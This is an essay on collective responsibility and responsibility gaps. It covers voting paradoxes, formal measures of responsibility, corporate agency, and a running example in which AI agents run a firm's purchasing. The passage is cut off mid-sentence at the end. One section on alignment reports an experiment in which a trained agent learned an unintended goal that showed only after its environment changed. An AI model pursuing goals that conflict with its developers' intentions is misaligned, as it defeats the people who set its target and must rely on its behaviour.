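# Collective responsibility and responsibility gaps for harms caused by firms and multi-agent AI systems

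## What responsibility, a responsibility gap and alignment are

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of a group, such as a firm or a state, for what its members cause together. A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no individual meets the conditions for blame. Much of the older writing on these subjects is about governments and companies, but since 2004 philosophers have also written about gaps that artificial intelligence (AI) may create. AI researchers judge systems by their alignment, which is how closely a system's behaviour or goals match a stated target. Responsibility and alignment are different, but people easily confuse them once something has gone wrong.

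Suppose a firm sells drain cleaner. A buyer switches to a cheaper ingredient from the firm's approved list. A packaging engineer who has to save plastic moves to a thinner bottle, which passes the pressure test with the old mixture. A warehouse planner puts the stock in a building that gets warm in summer but stays under the temperature limit on the label. When warm, the new mixture gives off gas that the old bottle would have held but the thinner one can't. In July, bottles burst in thirty people's hands and burn them. Nobody at the firm wanted this or broke a rule, and it was no one's job to test the three changes together.

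In another version of the case, AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions) do the three jobs. One orders ingredients, another picks the bottle and a third books the warehouse, each doing just what its instructions require. The same bottles burst and cause the same burns, but there is no longer a buyer, an engineer or a planner to question. That leaves the firm, the people who set up the AI agents, the company that trained the model, and the AI agents themselves, which may not be the sort of thing anyone can sensibly blame.

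### What "responsible" can mean

The buyer is causally responsible for the burns, since they would not have happened without the new ingredient. Causal responsibility implies nothing about fault. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), illustrates this with a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few would condemn her. If she instead belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means that blaming her would be fitting, whether or not anyone does. Moral responsibility can also make praise fitting, as when someone saves lives.

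The scientist also had duties before anything broke, such as checking the tubes for cracks and sealing the room. People also call these duties "responsibilities", in a forward-looking sense that concerns what someone ought to do or prevent. The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, warns against assuming that duty and blame always go together. A duty guides its holder's decisions, whereas blame is other people's response to what the holder has done, so something might have duties without being open to blame.

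Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished, and it can exist without moral responsibility. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can be a moral agent, meaning an agent able to grasp moral reasons and act on them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that a fine can compensate victims and deter carelessness whether or not the organisation is a moral agent. So the drain-cleaner firm may owe thirty people money even while it is unsettled whether anyone deserves blame.

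### When a person is to blame, and what excuses them

Most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral responsibility: control over what one does and knowledge of it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*). Many add moral competence.

Force, coercion and hypnosis all take away a person's control. It is less clear whether control requires that the person could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells a case that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones decides to do something. Black would have made him do it if he had wavered, but Jones does not waver, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that the relevant kind of control is acting from a process that is one's own and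 that responds to reasons, including moral ones.

Excuses in organisations tend to be weaker than hypnosis. Thompson observes that officials who plead that they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Having only poor options affects what they are responsible for but does not remove their responsibility. The packaging engineer had to save plastic, but still chose the bottle. Thompson also does not accept the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excused one person, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible.

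The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to show what a person must know to be blameworthy. John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John must, at least at first sight, be aware of what he is doing, of its wrongness (or the features that make it wrong), of its possible consequences, and of an alternative. If he mistakes the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

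Michael Zimmerman has argued since 1997 that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier wrong that they committed knowingly. On that view, blame is much rarer than people suppose, and organisations must cause many harms for which nobody is to blame. Others ask only what a person could and should have known. Thompson applies this standard to executives, and holds them responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee that particular one. Such mistakes are likely where a firm rewards speed, for example. So the buyer at the drain-cleaner firm may well have an excuse that is not available to a director who knew that three departments were changing one product without talking to each other.

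Moral competence is the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. In Susan Wolf's example, a sadistic dictator raises his son JoJo to be like him. JoJo knows what he is doing and does what he wants, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that responsibility requires moral competence. They think a cruel person can be blamed even if he cannot see what is wrong with cruelty. If responsibility does require moral competence, those who lack it, such as small children, are exempt from blame altogether, whereas force or ignorance excuses a person only for a particular act. The AI agents in the purchasing office would also be exempt if they lack moral competence.

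### Many hands and missing culprits

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual answers, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility, and he proposed examining each official's causal contribution and excuses.

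The problem of many hands is primarily the difficulty of finding out who is responsible for a harm that several people contributed to. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a case with several culprits whose shares of responsibility are very hard to determine. A responsibility gap is a worse problem because there is no culprit to find.

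In practice the two are harder to distinguish. Thompson writes that even after investigators have given everyone in a failed organisation their full share of blame, the harm may still be far greater than all the shares combined. That remainder looks much like a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that many hands produced gaps in bureaucracies and companies well before there were machines that learn. Andreas Matthias had traced the problem to such machines in 2004.

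Whether there is a gap also depends on how strict the test of responsibility is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a test common in computer science. Under this test, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent had some action that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. For example, suppose two factories each dump all the pollutant they have into a river where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

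| Factory A holds | Factory B holds | Responsible under this test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | neither, if they decide at the same time |

With 20 kg each, neither factory can save the fish alone, so neither is responsible even if just one of them dumps. Letting B decide second, after seeing what A did, narrows the responsibility gap. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, since it could have saved the fish by holding back too. If A dumps first, neither factory is responsible.

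Few people would excuse both factories, and Thompson's account gives a reason not to. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient for it. Each factory's dumping meets this condition, so if both knew what the pollutant does and neither acted under compulsion, both are to blame and there is no responsibility gap. A better test of causation does not close the gap in the drain cleaner case. Each change there was necessary for the harm, and each employee could have prevented it by leaving things as they were, but the employees lacked the knowledge needed for blame.

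### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps. A *culpability gap*, the kind discussed so far, exists where everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse, as when an automated car has a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A *moral accountability gap* exists where people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. Their example is a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system and cannot give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* exists where public bodies cannot explain themselves to citizens. Some US states, for example, used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not disclose why it failed. An *active responsibility gap* exists where the people who design or use a system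 do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the skill or the will to fulfil it.

The case of the bursting bottles involves some of these gaps but not others. The buyer, the engineer and the planner can each explain exactly why they acted as they did, so there is no gap in moral accountability, though there may well be one in culpability. Active responsibility was also missing, since nobody thought it their job to test the changes together. The firm can fix that by giving someone the job, much as Thompson recommends that organisations name overseers who will answer for their structure in future, but it would still have no one to blame for what happened in July. There can also be a gap in moral accountability without one in culpability. A doctor who ignores an order to double-check the diagnostic system is plainly to blame for what follows, even though she cannot explain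 the diagnosis.

If AI agents do these jobs, moral accountability may also be lost when nobody can find out why the purchasing agent preferred one ingredient to another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, that victims are less likely to get compensation, and that angry people without a proper target may blame a scapegoat. Liability can deal with compensation, but it does not by itself provide a fitting target for the anger.

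### Three kinds of collective

If no individual is to blame, perhaps the group is. Collins sorts groups by how they reach decisions. The United Kingdom has procedures for making decisions as a whole, can take moral considerations into account in doing so, and gives its members roles in carrying the decisions out. Other philosophers call this a group agent, meaning a group organised so that it has goals and judgments of its own and acts on them. A firm may be one too. Conservatives across several countries share goals and are disposed to help one another reach them, but they have no procedure for making decisions as a whole, so they are a coordinated group rather than an agent. Other actors, like the two factories on the river, are neither organised nor united by a goal, and their separate acts simply add up.

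Collins holds that only organised groups can have duties of their own. When someone says that conservatives or "the international community" must act, the charitable reading is that each member has a duty to respond to the others with the aim of getting the thing done. Bill Wringe and Gunnar Björnsson, among others, disagree, and have argued that people brought together by chance can have duties as a group.

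A multi-agent AI system, meaning several AI agents whose actions affect one another, could in principle be any of these kinds. The three agents at the drain-cleaner firm work inside an organisation that may be a group agent, even if they don't form one themselves. If they belonged to three unconnected companies, their case would be more like that of the factories.

### Alignment with what?

Whether a system is aligned depends on what it should be aligned with. The target may be its user's intentions, its developer's intentions, or a behaviour specification, which is a developer's written standard for how its model should act. These can conflict. For example, a system that does everything its user wants may breach its developer's specification. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that researchers often disagree about which object has to fit the target,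 as well as about the target itself.

Some people judge alignment by a system's goals and others by its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had behaved just as they wanted in training, and only moving the coin revealed that it had learned to do something else.

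However, goals are hard to observe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so alignment research in practice deals with behaviour. Definitions based on goals can also be very strict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that, under one such definition, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Joe Carlsmith's definition, which the same paper quotes, uses both behaviour and goals. It counts behaviour as misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives.

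Under all of these definitions, a bad result is not enough to show that a system is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. A broader usage counts any behaviour with harmful effects on society, including collective effects, as misaligned. But this allows people to decide after the event what the system should have been aligned with, so "misaligned" comes to mean little more than "harmful". The paper therefore argues that the target should be fixed in advance, which seems right. If the purchasing agent's target was the cheapest ingredient on the approved list, it was aligned with that target even though the bottles burst.

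Every judgment of responsibility or alignment has a bearer, the entity it is about. In the drain-cleaner case, one might call each AI agent aligned with its instructions, call the three together misaligned with the firm's aim of selling a safe product, and hold the firm responsible. If the purchasing agent had instead been pursuing a goal nobody gave it, it would be misaligned and perhaps exempt from blame, while the director who put it to work without checks might be responsible. These cases raise the question of whether the entity responsible for a harm must also be the misaligned one.

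## How a group can decide on a harm that every member opposed

A board can review a product as a whole and release it even though every member thinks it should not be released. Assigning a board to do that review, which nobody did in the drain-cleaner case, therefore might not prevent the harm.

Suppose that under the firm's charter, its three directors are to release a product only if demand is strong, the tests were adequate and the defect rate is tolerable. The directors vote on each question separately, and the majority's answer counts as the board's.

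| | Is demand strong? | Were the tests adequate? | Is the defect rate tolerable? | Should the firm release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Director B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no, but the charter requires release |

A worries about defects, B distrusts the tests and C thinks few people will buy the product, so all three oppose releasing it. Yet two of the three directors vote yes on each question, so the charter requires release. If they had voted on the release itself, they would have rejected it unanimously. Suppose that A was right about the defects and the product later injures people.

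A group's votes can produce a decision that every member opposed, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma* or doctrinal paradox. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, retells the version that the philosopher Philip Pettit brought into the debate about responsibility. A three-member committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to buy a safety device. The members vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each member votes no on a different question, so every question passes two to one and the pay cut goes through. The spouses of the poorer workers then complain. Each member can reply that he or she opposed the cut, and Pettit concluded that the spouses can blame only the group.

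Groups usually have a good reason to vote on premises in this way. A court must explain its judgments, and a firm may have to show a regulator that a product met each condition for release. If the three directors had voted only on the release, they would have rejected the product but could not have given the engineers a reason that most directors accepted, because a majority thought demand was strong, a majority thought the tests were adequate, and a majority thought the defects were tolerable. They might also have contradicted themselves a month later, when a similar product raised one of the same questions. Voting on premises keeps a group's decisions consistent with its findings, but it can produce a decision that every member opposes.

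Three directors can answer three yes-or-no questions in 512 ways. The board releases the product in 64 of them, and in 6 of those 64 every director opposes the release. Real directors don't answer at random, so these counts are only a rough guide to the risk, but they suggest that the dilemma is neither extremely rare nor common.

### Did the votes make a difference?

One possible excuse for the directors is that no single vote mattered. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, offers a way to measure how much each vote mattered. A voter's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the outcome depended on that voter's vote. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters must switch sides before the count is 6 to 5 and one more switch would reverse the result.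 So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, the outcome already depends on each vote for the winner, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. Those who voted for the loser did not cause the victory, so their degree is 0.

| Vote | k | Degree for each person on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001 to 0 | 500 | 1/501 |
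| Release, with each question carried 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Release, with each question carried 3 to 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each of the six winning voters in a 6 to 5 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also gives an example in which one voter casts a block of eight votes that decides the election and has a degree of 1. Another voter has a degree of 1/2, because that person's vote becomes decisive only if the first voter splits the block four to four.

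In the release case, all six yes votes were decisive. If A had voted no on demand, demand would have failed by two votes to one, and under the charter the product would not have been released. The same is true of A's yes vote on the tests and of the two yes votes that B and C each cast. Each director therefore has a degree of 1, the highest possible, and none can offer the excuse that the product would have been released anyway.

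The last row of the table shows that the degree of responsibility does not measure blame. Three enthusiastic directors who said yes to everything would each have a degree of only 1/2, half that of three directors who opposed the release. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they accept that a moral judgment needs both. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but it seems unlikely that many people would judge the enthusiastic directors less harshly than the opposed ones.

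Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns less responsibility to anyone who has a backup. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, and his is 0 because his rock didn't break it. Thompson, who rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, would presumably not reduce Suzy's responsibility.

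If there is a gap in the release case, it comes from excuses, not from missing causes. The obvious excuse is ignorance. Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

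The same calculation works for a director. Suppose that, as far as A knows, each of B's and C's answers is equally likely to be yes or no. Given A's own answers, 9 of the 64 possible combinations lead to release. In 8 of them A could have prevented the release alone by changing a yes to a no, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. In the other it is 1/2. The average over all 64 combinations is about 0.13, which is A's degree of blame. Now suppose A had good reason to be sure that at least one colleague shared the worry about defects. A would then have expected the defect question to fail and the product not to be released, so A's degree of blame is 0. If B had equally good reason to expect the test question to fail, and C the demand question, all three directors have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

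That looks like a real responsibility gap, but only if the directors' confidence was reasonable. If the three directors could have asked one another before the meeting, they would need to explain why they didn't.

### Could the directors have done otherwise?

Another excuse is that the directors had no acceptable alternative. Braham and van Hees (2009) apply this idea to Pettit's committee in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. On their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct was a cause of the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

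Their test of causation resembles Thompson's. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. For example, three hikers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have lifted it. No single hiker was necessary, but each was a necessary member of a pair that would have been enough, so each helped to cause the rescue.

A person has the opportunity to do otherwise if they could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if they could not have prevented it. Suppose two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, but each could have avoided being a cause of the death, so both are responsible. Braham and van Hees measure this opportunity by an action's "avoidance potential", the number of situations that could reasonably arise in which the action would not be a cause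 of the outcome. A person who helped cause an outcome is responsible for it if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

A director who says no to all three questions cannot be a cause of the release. So each director had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential, but taking it meant giving at least one answer the director thought false. If doing so was reasonable, all three are responsible for the release; otherwise, none of them is. Braham and van Hees say Pettit's argument is incomplete because he never settles this point. They think insincere voting is often acceptable when people disagree about interests or values, but are more hesitant to accept it when a committee of experts votes on facts.

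The directors were voting largely on facts, and a firm whose directors misreport their views on test results has a different problem. Honesty is therefore a better excuse for them than for voters in an election, but it doesn't excuse all of them equally. Braham and van Hees mention Frank Hindriks's argument that it is always reasonable to express a true proposition, so we can hold people to account for voting in line with a mistaken belief. A was right about the defects, while B and C told the board that the rate was tolerable. If B and C looked at the data carelessly, they are to blame for that answer, whatever they thought about releasing the product.

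The directors may also have been able to prevent the release without voting dishonestly. Once the votes were counted, they could all see that the board was about to do something none of them wanted. Unless the charter made the result binding immediately, any of them could have asked for a delay or proposed a vote on the release itself. The members in Pettit's example have a better excuse, because he supposes that they may not have been able to foresee the result of the procedure.

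### How rare gaps are, and what it costs to rule them out

In 2011 Braham and van Hees argued that responsibility gaps, which they call voids, are unlikely in committees. Some voids, as in Pettit's case, exist only if morality forbids strategic voting. Others require every member to hold a false but justified belief about what the rest will do, as the three overconfident directors did. Braham and van Hees thought the conditions for this second kind were so peculiar that nobody needs to worry about it.

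Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), concede that these arguments are not very convincing outside committees. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. They go to different places, both equally likely, and miss each other. Neither could have made this less likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees also cite a more serious case with a related structure, a sharecropping arrangement in India that one economist considers a source of poverty. In a firm, two departments that each guess what the other will do are closer to the two friends than to a committee. The argument that gaps are rare is therefore weakest for harms like the one that began with the drain cleaner.

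A better procedure could rule out gaps altogether, but it can leave responsibility *fragmented*, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist, and could have made that less likely by voting for Charlie, but she is not responsible for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the choice of field, and only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

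Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure that can never produce a responsibility gap or fragment responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome whatever the others do. The theorem applies only where there are at least three possible outcomes, because with two, such as releasing a product or not, there are no separate features for people to be responsible for. It covers a board that can also release the product with a warning label. A procedure without a dictator may still avoid both problems in a particular decision, but it cannot guarantee this for every way its members might act.

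Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps, because gaps would let culpable managers escape responsibility for disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal. But fragmentation makes it hard to compare one person's responsibility with another's, and it can separate responsibility from what people value. In the 2000 US presidential election, most of Ralph Nader's supporters were much closer politically to Al Gore than to George W. Bush. Braham and van Hees still hold his supporters in Florida and New Hampshire responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Gore would have made them less likely to be a cause of it. So opposing an outcome, even strongly, does not in itself excuse helping to cause it. The directors' "no" in the last column of the table therefore does not clear them, and they need one of the other excuses.

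### Which voting rules leave gaps

Some voting rules leave responsibility gaps even where insincere voting is acceptable. According to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), Duijf and Van De Putte worked out which rules do so among procedures where a group votes on criteria and the results determine its decision. They assume that members know the rule but have no idea how the others will vote. A member is not responsible for a decision if no other ballot would have been a safer way to avoid it. One ballot is safer than another if it avoids the decision in every case where the other does, and in at least one more.

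There can be no gap if a yes on a given criterion always pushes the decision the same way. The release rule meets this condition because a yes never makes release less likely. The safest ballot for avoiding release is three noes, and the board cannot release anything unless at least two directors vote differently, which makes those directors responsible. A procedure is also free of gaps only if every ballot that is a best way of avoiding a decision counts against that decision. Otherwise, all the members could cast that ballot and still get the decision, and each could truthfully say that there was no safer way to vote.

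A group can decide on a harm that every member opposed when the effect of one answer depends on another. For example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. The government should adopt the policy only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and either produces a needed food surplus or produces none where none is needed. All three experts report that there would be no inequality, that there would be a surplus, and that nobody needs one, so the government rejects the policy. An expert who wanted to avoid rejection had no safer answer to give. Denying the surplus could have caused the rejection if the other two had reported a need, and changing the answer about the need could have backfired in a similar way. If experts are responsible only when they had a safer answer, nobody is responsible for the rejection.

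That verdict is odd, because all three experts judged that the government should reject the policy, and it did. If the policy turns out to have been badly needed, it would be natural to ask all three why they recommended rejecting it. The result is more useful as a warning about rules under which a yes can count toward either outcome than as a reason to excuse people who got the decision they recommended.

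### Taking turns

Letting people act in turn can also narrow a responsibility gap, as it did for the two factories. Jiang and Naumov keep the strict test from that case, which is whether a person could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen.

This makes a large difference for the release board. If the directors vote at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the product is held back, because the other two could outvote that director on every question. All 64 ways of voting that lead to release are therefore gaps. If the directors vote in the order A, B, C, only 8 of the 64 are gaps. In the original case, A has already said no on defects when B votes, so B could have stopped the release by saying no on defects too. After B's actual vote, C could still have stopped it by saying no on either the tests or the defects. B and C are therefore both responsible, and A isn't. The 8 remaining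 gaps are the cases in which A and B both say yes to everything. In those cases, A could not have guaranteed that the product was held back, B could still have been outvoted by A and C, and C's vote could not change the outcome.

So when directors vote in turn, reluctant directors count as responsible under the strict test, but enthusiastic ones do not. This is a fault in the test and does not excuse the enthusiasts, whom Braham and van Hees would hold responsible. The strict test is best read as a test of who had control, and even then it is demanding.

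Jiang and Naumov also worry about *diffusion*, where more than one agent is responsible and each can blame another. Having the agents choose in the right order sometimes avoids both problems. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume, and they forget to agree on a colour. If they choose at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

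In other cases, no order of decisions helps. If a prisoner will be executed unless a clemency board and the governor both agree to spare him, either can cause the execution by refusing, but neither can prevent it alone. If the board goes first and refuses, it can say that the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say that it was already too late to prevent the execution.

A firm might therefore want to check its procedures for gaps in advance. To rule them out, it must show that for *every* course of action that ends in harm, *some* agent had an action that would have prevented the harm for *every* choice the later agents could make. Computer scientists classify problems by how many times they alternate between "every" and "some". Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is complete for the class with three such layers, Π₃, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that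 class. Checking for diffusion is complete for the two-layer class, Π₂. Checking that a procedure has neither problem is also Π₂-complete, which is surprising because one might expect it to be at least as hard as checking for gaps alone.

Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, no method for any of these checks has a worst-case running time that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Anyone can list all 512 ways of voting on a three-person board, but thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion possible combinations of choices, and a large firm or a team of AI agents may have far more. Even then, the designer may be able to choose rules simple enough to check. Finding out after a failure which agent in an AI team went wrong is a different task with its own difficulties.

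### Does the designer answer for the gap?

When nobody can be blamed for a harm, we may want to blame whoever created that situation. Jiang and Naumov make this idea precise in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. An agent is *second-order responsible* for a harm if nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary way and that agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be. For example, if a reviewer fails to review a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, there is a responsibility gap, and the chair is second-order responsible for the missing review. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, there is a gap at the second order too.

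In the 8 gaps that remain when the release board votes in turn, both A and B are second-order responsible, because if either had said no to even one question, some later director could have stopped the release and would have been responsible for not doing so.

Third-order and higher responsibility works in the same way. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n agents acts once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable at the start, at least one agent is responsible at order n or lower. If three factories, each with 20 kg of pollutant, decide in turn whether to dump it and the first one does, that factory is third-order responsible for the dead fish. Checking whether responsibility up to order d is enough to close every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order raises the problem's complexity by two levels.

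These agents need not include the designer of the procedure, but we can easily add one by treating the choice of procedure as the first move. A designer who could have chosen a procedure without gaps is, by definition, second-order responsible for every gap in the chosen one. Such a procedure is easy to find for harmful releases. The charter could let any director block a release, which would make each director responsible for any release that went ahead. It could also let any director order a recall.

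This works because the firm knows which choice is dangerous. It is harder with a medicine that may injure patients if released and let them die if withheld. If each director can block the release, nobody is responsible, by the strict test, for a harmful delay, which is the clemency problem again. Jiang and Naumov report a result by Naumov and Tao that, among procedures with several rounds in which everyone sees all earlier moves, the only ones without gaps are "elected dictatorships". In these, however the rounds go, at some point a single agent can settle the decision either way. A designer may be right to risk a gap rather than give anyone that much power.

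Second-order responsibility therefore does not by itself imply blame. The designer of the release board may have had good reasons for voting on premises, and is open to blame only if a better procedure was available and the designer knew, or should have known, about the risk. With three directors and three questions, a designer can easily find the problem by drawing up a small table. Ignorance is a more plausible excuse for a procedure with hundreds of interacting parts, given the complexity results, but a designer who knowingly builds something too complicated to check can hardly rely on that excuse.

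The designers are often the members themselves. Braham and van Hees point out that who is responsible depends on how much of the history one considers. A member who voted against a decision may look innocent if we consider only the vote, but not if the committee could never have met without that member's agreement to join. Similarly, directors who wrote the charter, or kept it after seeing what it could do, cannot easily blame it. This seems the strongest form of the idea because it relies on something the directors knew about and could have changed.

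Holding the designer responsible does not work in every case. Nobody designed the arrangement between the two friends who missed each other. A charter may have been written by a committee whose members voted at the same time, in which case the theorem about taking turns does not apply. And a designer who is responsible for a gap is responsible for having left nobody in charge, which may be a much smaller wrong than injuring the product's buyers. If the designers of the release board also have a good excuse, the remaining candidate is the firm itself. But List (2019) warns in *Group Responsibility* that the wish to avoid a gap does not prove that the group is responsible.

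## The firm as a responsible agent

Some philosophers think that a firm itself can be to blame. They argue that a firm can be a group agent, with its own goals and judgments, and that some firms also meet the conditions that make a person open to blame. Their critics think that only people meet these conditions.

### From individual acts to corporate intentions

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have intentions, and that we can therefore hold it morally responsible. He distinguished a crowd, which is an *aggregate* and no more than the people in it, from a corporation, which is a *conglomerate*. A conglomerate's identity does not consist in the identities of its members, so it can survive the departure of all of them.

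According to French, a corporation can act intentionally because it has an *internal decision structure*, which consists of an organisation chart showing who holds what power and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. In one of his examples, three executives of an oil company read reports from the lower ranks and vote to join a uranium cartel. Even if one of them is hoping for a promotion and another just wants to go home, the company joined the cartel for its own reasons, provided that the executives had the authority to decide, followed the procedure and implemented an established company policy.

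French relied here on Donald Davidson's view that one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Hamlet means to kill the man behind the curtain but does not mean to kill Polonius, although the man is Polonius. Similarly, "three executives voted" and "the company joined a cartel" can describe the same event, and the company's reasons explain it only under the second description.

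John Danley objected in 1980 that official structures do not reflect how corporations really make decisions. If two vice-presidents settle a matter over lunch, their decision may not count as the company's under the organisation chart. A natural reply is to include the firm's informal rules. If everyone at the firm treats lunchtime agreements as binding and carries them out, those agreements pass the firm's actual test for a company decision. But including informal rules makes it less clear which acts are the firm's own than it was on French's chart.

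French's example also involves a deliberate act, whereas the drain-cleaner firm did not intend to burn its customers. In 1984 French proposed a *principle of responsive adjustment* to deal with unintended harms. If an agent learns that its conduct caused harm and does not change that conduct, we may hold it responsible for the earlier harm, even though the harm was unintended. This gives a firm a reason to learn from accidents. The principle is less helpful in assigning responsibility for the first thirty burns, which happened before the firm had a chance to adjust.

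### How a firm can hold a view that its directors reject

List and Pettit start with a general definition of an agent. On their definition, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings to bring about what it would like, given how it takes things to be. Even a thermostat arguably qualifies, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off to reach it, so it is not surprising that a firm can qualify too.

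Anthony Quinton thought that talk of groups having goals and beliefs was only a metaphor. When we say that the working class is determined to resist a law, he argued, we mean that all or most workers are. List accepts that this may be right about a class, but not about a firm. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and if a good explanation needs a property, we have at least some reason to think the property is real. This argument is only as strong as the claim that economists cannot explain what firms do without attributing goals and beliefs to them.

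A firm's beliefs may also differ from its members' beliefs, because a firm has to keep its decisions consistent over time. Pettit illustrates this with a political party that votes at different times on taxes, defence and other spending. The same can happen at the drain-cleaner firm if the directors cannot keep the price fixed, buy a thicker bottle and maintain the profit per bottle all at once.

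| | March: keep the price fixed? | June: buy the thicker bottle? | September: promise investors the same profit per bottle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | no |
| Director B | yes | no | yes |
| Director C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes, but the firm could not keep the promise |

Each director has a consistent plan, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. Unlike in the discursive dilemma, no charter forces this result. The board could reopen an earlier decision, but by September it may have printed price lists and signed a contract for the bottles. If it stands by those decisions, it must refuse to make the promise that two of the three directors want to make. The firm then plans on lower profits, and only A agrees with the plan. If A retires and a director who thinks like B takes the seat, the firm will be acting on a judgment that nobody on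 its board shares.

The board cannot avoid the problem with a cleverer way of counting votes. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for suitably connected questions, no voting procedure can do all of the following:

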